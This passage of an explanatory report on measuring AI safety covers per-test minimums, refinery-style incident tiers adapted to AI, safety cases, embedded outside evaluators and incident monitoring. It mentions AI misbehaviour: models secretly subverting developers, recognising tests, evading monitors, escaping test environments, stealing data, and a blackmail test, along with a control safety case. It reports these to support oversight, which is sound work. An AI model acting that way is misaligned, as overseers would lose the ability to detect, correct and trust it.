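| B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.850 | Fails on honest reporting |
| C | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.830 | Passes |

Model C has the lowest average but is the only one that passes. A company whose chatbot never reads outside material could drop the minimum for prompt injection, and Model A would then pass too.

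Real models show the same pattern. In the dashboard that Emmerson and colleagues built around the EU's Code of Practice, the developers xAI and Z.ai both get a C+ overall, with 59.6 and 59.3 points. But xAI scores ten points higher on cyberattacks (71.2 against 61.1), and Z.ai scores almost seven points higher on harmful manipulation (48.1 against 41.4). If a developer needed at least 45 points in every category, Z.ai would pass and xAI would fail. Euro NCAP, Europe's crash-test program, has used such minimums for years. To earn five stars, a car needs a certain score in each area of testing, however well it does in the others.

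If a model must meet a minimum score on every test, a single unlucky result can fail a safe model. Suppose a safe model has a 5% chance of failing any one test by accident, and the accidents are independent. With three tests, its chance of failing at least one is 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%. With 17, the number of benchmarks on Gray Swan's tracker, it is about 58%. Testers can reduce accidental failures by using larger samples or allowing a second attempt, but retesting also gives an unsafe model another chance to pass. Developers also have little reason to improve a score that is already above the minimum, and results may bunch just above it, as English ambulance times did at eight minutes.

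Another difficulty with turning a profile back into a ranking is that the ranking can be unstable. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt compare a benchmark to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. They studied 18 existing rankings, some based on average scores and others on the models' places on each task. The more the order of the models varied from task to task, the more the overall ranking shifted after changes that should not have mattered.

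Adding weak competitors is one such change. In this invented example, the overall order depends on each model's average place.

| | Two models | After C and D join |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| Task 2 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| Task 3 | B, A | B, C, D, A |
| A's average place | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| B's average place | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Adding the two newcomers puts B ahead of A, even though neither newcomer comes close to winning. This could not happen if A beat B on every task. Tasks that measure different kinds of safety will often produce different rankings, so the makers of a broad benchmark have to either accept a less stable overall ranking or publish the profile without a ranking.

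### The oil industry's four tiers

Even a good profile of test results can't show whether a company keeps its safeguards in working order. Refineries had no standard measures of this at the time of the Texas City explosion, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022). In 2007 the board asked the steelworkers' union and the American Petroleum Institute (API), a trade association, to develop some. API published Recommended Practice 754 in 2010 and a third edition in 2021.

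The standard sorts indicators into four tiers, from most lagging to most leading. Tiers 1 and 2 count unplanned releases of material that did harm or were large enough to do so. CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), a guide from an engineers' organization, gives the thresholds in use at the time. A fire or explosion belonged in Tier 1 if it cost the company at least $100,000 directly, and in Tier 2 if it cost at least $2,500. An injury from a release counted as Tier 1 if it kept a worker off the job for a day or more. A fall from a ladder did not count unless a chemical release caused it, so a refinery could not improve this number by preventing slips.

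To compare sites of different sizes, companies calculate

*event rate = number of events × 200,000 ÷ hours worked*

About 100 full-time employees work 200,000 hours in a year, so a refinery with 1,000 full-time workers and three Tier 1 events in a year would have a rate of 0.3 events per 200,000 hours.

Tier 3 counts events that challenged the safeguards without causing a serious release, such as filling a tank beyond its safe limit. Tier 4 tracks the upkeep of the safeguards. The American Petroleum Institute's *API Presentation to U.S. CSB Panel Discussion* (2012) lists examples including inspections of critical equipment, training on schedule and emergency drills. Companies have to use all four tiers but choose their own indicators for Tiers 3 and 4, because plants differ in their equipment and hazards. At Texas City, a Tier 4 indicator could have recorded overdue repairs to gauges and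 alarms while the injury rate was still improving.

Nobody has an agreed version for AI. The right-hand column below is a sketch of what one might contain.

| Tier | Refinery | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A release that kills someone or forces a neighborhood to evacuate | An agent breaks into another company's systems, or a thief copies model weights |
| 2 | A smaller release that injures a worker | An agent leaks or deletes one customer's files |
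| 3 | A relief valve opens as designed | A monitor stops an agent that is trying to leave its test environment |
| 4 | Share of safety inspections done on time | Share of agent sessions under monitoring, time taken to fix known flaws, results of shutdown drills |

Some parts of the standard would need to change. A few engineers can run millions of agents, so events per million agent tasks would be a better measure than events per hour worked. Developers would also have to agree on what counts as one event. The July attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of OpenAI agents, and a company could record it as one event or several hundred. API's third edition made severity weighting mandatory, which would reduce this problem but not remove it.

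Tiers 3 and 4 give the earliest warning but are the hardest to compare. The American Petroleum Institute's *Recommended Practice 754* page recommends Tiers 1 and 2 for public reporting and reserves Tiers 3 and 4 for internal use. An increase in Tier 3 events may mean either that safeguards are under more strain or that a new monitor is catching attempts the old one missed. A company can also complete every inspection on time by making them superficial.

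Refiners adopted the standard quickly, and companies with 91% of American refining capacity reported their 2011 data to the American Petroleum Institute (API). But when API described the benefits in 2012, it cited attendance at webinars and talks by users of the standard, which is weak evidence that refineries had fewer accidents. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board accepted the standard in 2022 but noted that the drafting committee had included no regulators, environmental groups or community leaders. If AI developers wrote such a standard by themselves, critics could fairly raise the same objection.

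### Safety cases

In a safety case, the developer has to argue openly that a system is safe enough for a particular use, whereas a list of indicators leaves readers to work that out themselves. The developer divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Readers can then see which evidence the conclusion depends on and challenge the weakest part.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by thezvi, contains four linked claims about OpenAI's models that Apollo Research will examine. Together, the claims support the conclusion that the models are not secretly working against their developers. The table's middle column is based on the access OpenAI has promised Apollo, and the last column adds possible objections.

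| Claim | Possible evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training data and records of interventions | Training rewarded a loophole that nobody noticed |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Results of tests and deliberate attacks | The models recognized the tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | Behavior that monitors flagged | The monitors missed attempts |
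| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Trials of the monitors | A model can plan without writing its plan down |

Listing the claims like this shows how they depend on one another. A year without flagged attempts is good evidence for the third claim only if the fourth is true. The format also makes overconfidence easier to spot. If a conclusion requires all four claims, and each independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 81% (0.95⁴).

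Self-driving cars have a standard for such arguments, UL 4600, which the safety organization UL first published in 2020. Philip Koopman, the critic of disengagement reports, was its main author. The standard lists hazards and engineering problems that the case has to address and requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't set a maximum crash rate. Once the cars are on the road, companies also have to track indicators that would show if an assumption in the case was wrong. California's new rules also require a safety case, but they leave the company to make its own argument.

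The UK's AI Security Institute has helped develop templates for AI safety cases. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model can't add much to the danger of cyberattacks because it fails at tasks such attacks would require. This argument no longer holds once models improve enough to do those tasks. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that a model might try to steal data, and argues that the safeguards would stop it. Its evidence comes from exercises in which testers try to make a model defeat the safeguards. OpenAI also refers to its own safety cases, and the research group Transluce will see some of them during its work at the company.

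The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to reach a particular conclusion. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review in 2009, found that it was full of errors and that the people responsible had assumed from the start that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the engineer Nancy Leveson warns that confirmation bias is a general danger, since people who set out to prove a system safe tend to notice the evidence that supports them.

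A reviewer can counter this by using the same evidence to write an argument that the system is unsafe. The reviewer needs access to that evidence, and the developer of an AI system holds most of it internally.

### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic gave outside evaluators much more of this access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish some of its safety evidence because it would help attackers or is commercially sensitive, so outsiders will study the evidence and publish their conclusions. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of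 the models.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have weaker rights. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

A developer's internal data can reveal changes that a safety benchmark score doesn't measure. In its first results from such data, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely because AI was helping with the research. METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. A refusal rate, for example, would not have changed with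 the pace of research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up, so readers can see METR's conclusion but have to trust its judgment for much of the rest.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors. They have narrower assignments than METR has at Anthropic.

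| Assessor | Subject | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to publish what employees say |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
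| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about its terms. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions of confidential information. Transluce controls the rest of its report, takes no payment, and will disclose which requests OpenAI declined. The unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the managers under assessment will read the redacted parts. But the terms also ban publishing results about internal models, which could matter a great deal because a company may use its most capable model for months before releasing it.

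Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't redact a finding just because it is unfavorable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told Apollo, Apollo can report the refusal. These rules are useful, but a reader who learns that OpenAI withheld something can't tell whether it was a trade secret or the most worrying result in the study.

Critics have focused on the assessors' limited access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of them can read OpenAI's internal chat and that only two seem to be allowed to interview employees. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such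 work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. thezvi points out a larger gap, which is that none of the four assignments is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

Time is another limit. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes them describing the agents as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, but the quoted words are the researchers' own.

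The developers also choose who assesses them. In early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control, according to sources cited in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over full reports. California's and New York's laws don't require this kind of access, so for now a developer can end it.

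### Incidents and monitoring after release

Incident reports show what went wrong in use, including failures that no tester anticipated. Reporting rules determine which incidents are counted. The EU's Code of Practice sets its shortest deadlines for incidents involving critical infrastructure and cybersecurity. It allows ten days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. California shortens its usual deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both sets of rules concentrate on severe events and leave out most near misses, which a refinery would record in Tier 3.

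A total can be hard to interpret. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents at OpenAI that showed a "loss of control", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Eighty is alarming if each resembled that attack. To compare OpenAI with another developer, however, a regulator would also need to know how severe the other 79 were, how many tasks the agents performed and how hard each company had looked for incidents:

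*reported incidents = tasks × true incident rate × share noticed × share reported*

Imagine two developers whose agents each perform ten million tasks.

| | Open developer | Secretive developer |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 50 | 100 |
| Share noticed | 80% | 30% |
| Share of those reported | 100% | 50% |
| Incidents in the public count | 40 | 15 |

The open developer has half as many incidents but reports more than twice as many. Anthropic faced a similar problem in May 2025, when its long report on Claude Opus 4 described the blackmail test and headlines presented the model as a schemer. Today Headline's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* warned that this reaction could make other companies less forthcoming. But OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report a month earlier, and Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late, so the headlines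 about Claude can't have caused either decision.

Regulators can reduce the penalty for openness. American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't fine them for unintentional violations they report within ten days. Developers could also estimate how many incidents they miss by planting harmless test incidents. If the open developer's monitors caught 24 of 30 planted incidents, or 80%, its 40 reports would suggest about 50 real incidents. That estimate would be too low if real incidents were harder to spot than planted ones.

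Monitoring supplies most of these reports, but when violations are rare, most of its alerts can be false alarms. Suppose one agent session in 100,000 involves a serious violation, and a monitor catches 90% of violations but also flags 1% of harmless sessions. In a million sessions, it will flag about nine violations and 10,000 harmless sessions. People or a second, more expensive model then have to sort through the alerts to find the nine. A developer that tunes its monitor to produce fewer alerts will also record fewer incidents, so auditors should ask for the monitor's settings along with the incident count.

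Slow harms, such as a gradual loss of writing skill, rarely appear in either system, because no single event prompts anyone to file a report.

### Keeping a test useful

Benchmarks will remain part of every broader approach, because they cost little to run and are easy to repeat. Their makers can do a good deal to keep them useful for longer. The survey of 210 benchmarks by Yu and colleagues found that 89% used fixed data, which developers can train on once it is public. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, tried to prevent this with AILuminate, a safety benchmark it released in December 2024. It wrote 24,000 prompts across 12 types of hazard, gave developers half for practice and kept the rest private.

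Replacing questions makes old and new scores harder to compare. One solution is to run both versions on the same models for a while. If five models average 90% on the old version and 84% on the new one, the new questions are probably harder, so a six-point drop in the next model's score may not mean the model is worse. Yu and colleagues also want testers to record the exact model, date of access, instructions, scoring rules and version of any AI judge, since a small change in the instructions can change a model's answers.

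Listing what a benchmark doesn't test takes little work. If a jailbreak benchmark came with a note that it doesn't cover long conversations, a buyer who needs a chatbot for counseling would know to look for other evidence. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) clearly listed such limits. Most (94%) included some acknowledgment of uncertainty, but usually in a disclaimer rather than in the score.

Putting the uncertainty into the score takes little work. A model that passes 392 of 400 prompts has a pass rate of 98%, with a 95% range of about 96.1% to 99.0%. A rival at 97% may be just as good. For a model that never fails, the calculation that RAND applied to traffic deaths becomes a simple rule:

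*highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests*

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million similar requests. This estimate assumes that real requests resemble those in the test. Because they often don't, Yu and colleagues recommend treating a benchmark's failure rate as a minimum estimate of the risk in real use and adding a safety margin, much as engineers build a bridge to carry more than its expected load. Nobody yet has good data on how large the margin should be for AI.

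Test makers also have to decide when to retire a saturated test. OpenAI has said it regularly updates its evaluations because older ones stop showing meaningful differences. Test makers should still keep the old test as a minimum in a profile, because a later model may get worse at something earlier models did well.

### Cost and readability

Broader evidence is expensive to gather. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. A public list of prompts costs very little by comparison, and a small developer can run it in an afternoon.

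Who pays an evaluator also affects its independence. Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, but *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic considers pooled or government funding better. With a shared fund, a developer could not punish a critical evaluator by ending its contract. The developers would still have to agree on how much each pays, and someone would have to choose the evaluators.

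Broader measures take more time to read. A safety case may run to hundreds of pages, and few people outside the field could say whether a rise in Tier 3 events is good news. Summarizing the results helps, but it can bring back the single number. AILuminate covers 12 hazards but gives each system an overall grade, from "poor" to "excellent". The dashboard of Emmerson and colleagues separates four risks and lets users open each one to see the benchmarks behind it. But its top row, which a newspaper could print alone, gives each company a letter grade, and the points beneath that letter are the simple average of the four scores.

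The same dashboard lets users decide how much a model's general ability should count against it:

*score = safety^(1 − w) × (100 − capability)^w*

Suppose one model scores 80 for safety and 65 for capability, and a less capable one scores 60 and 30. The first leads by 80 to 60 when *w* is zero, but the second leads by about 65 to 53 when *w* is 0.5. Being able to adjust *w* helps a careful reader see that the ranking depends on a choice, but it also lets a company's marketing department look for the setting that puts its model first.

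A short summary can state which minimums a system meets instead of giving an average. "Meets two of three minimums; fails on prompt injection" is about as easy to print as "84%", and it shows the owner of an email agent which weakness to ask about.
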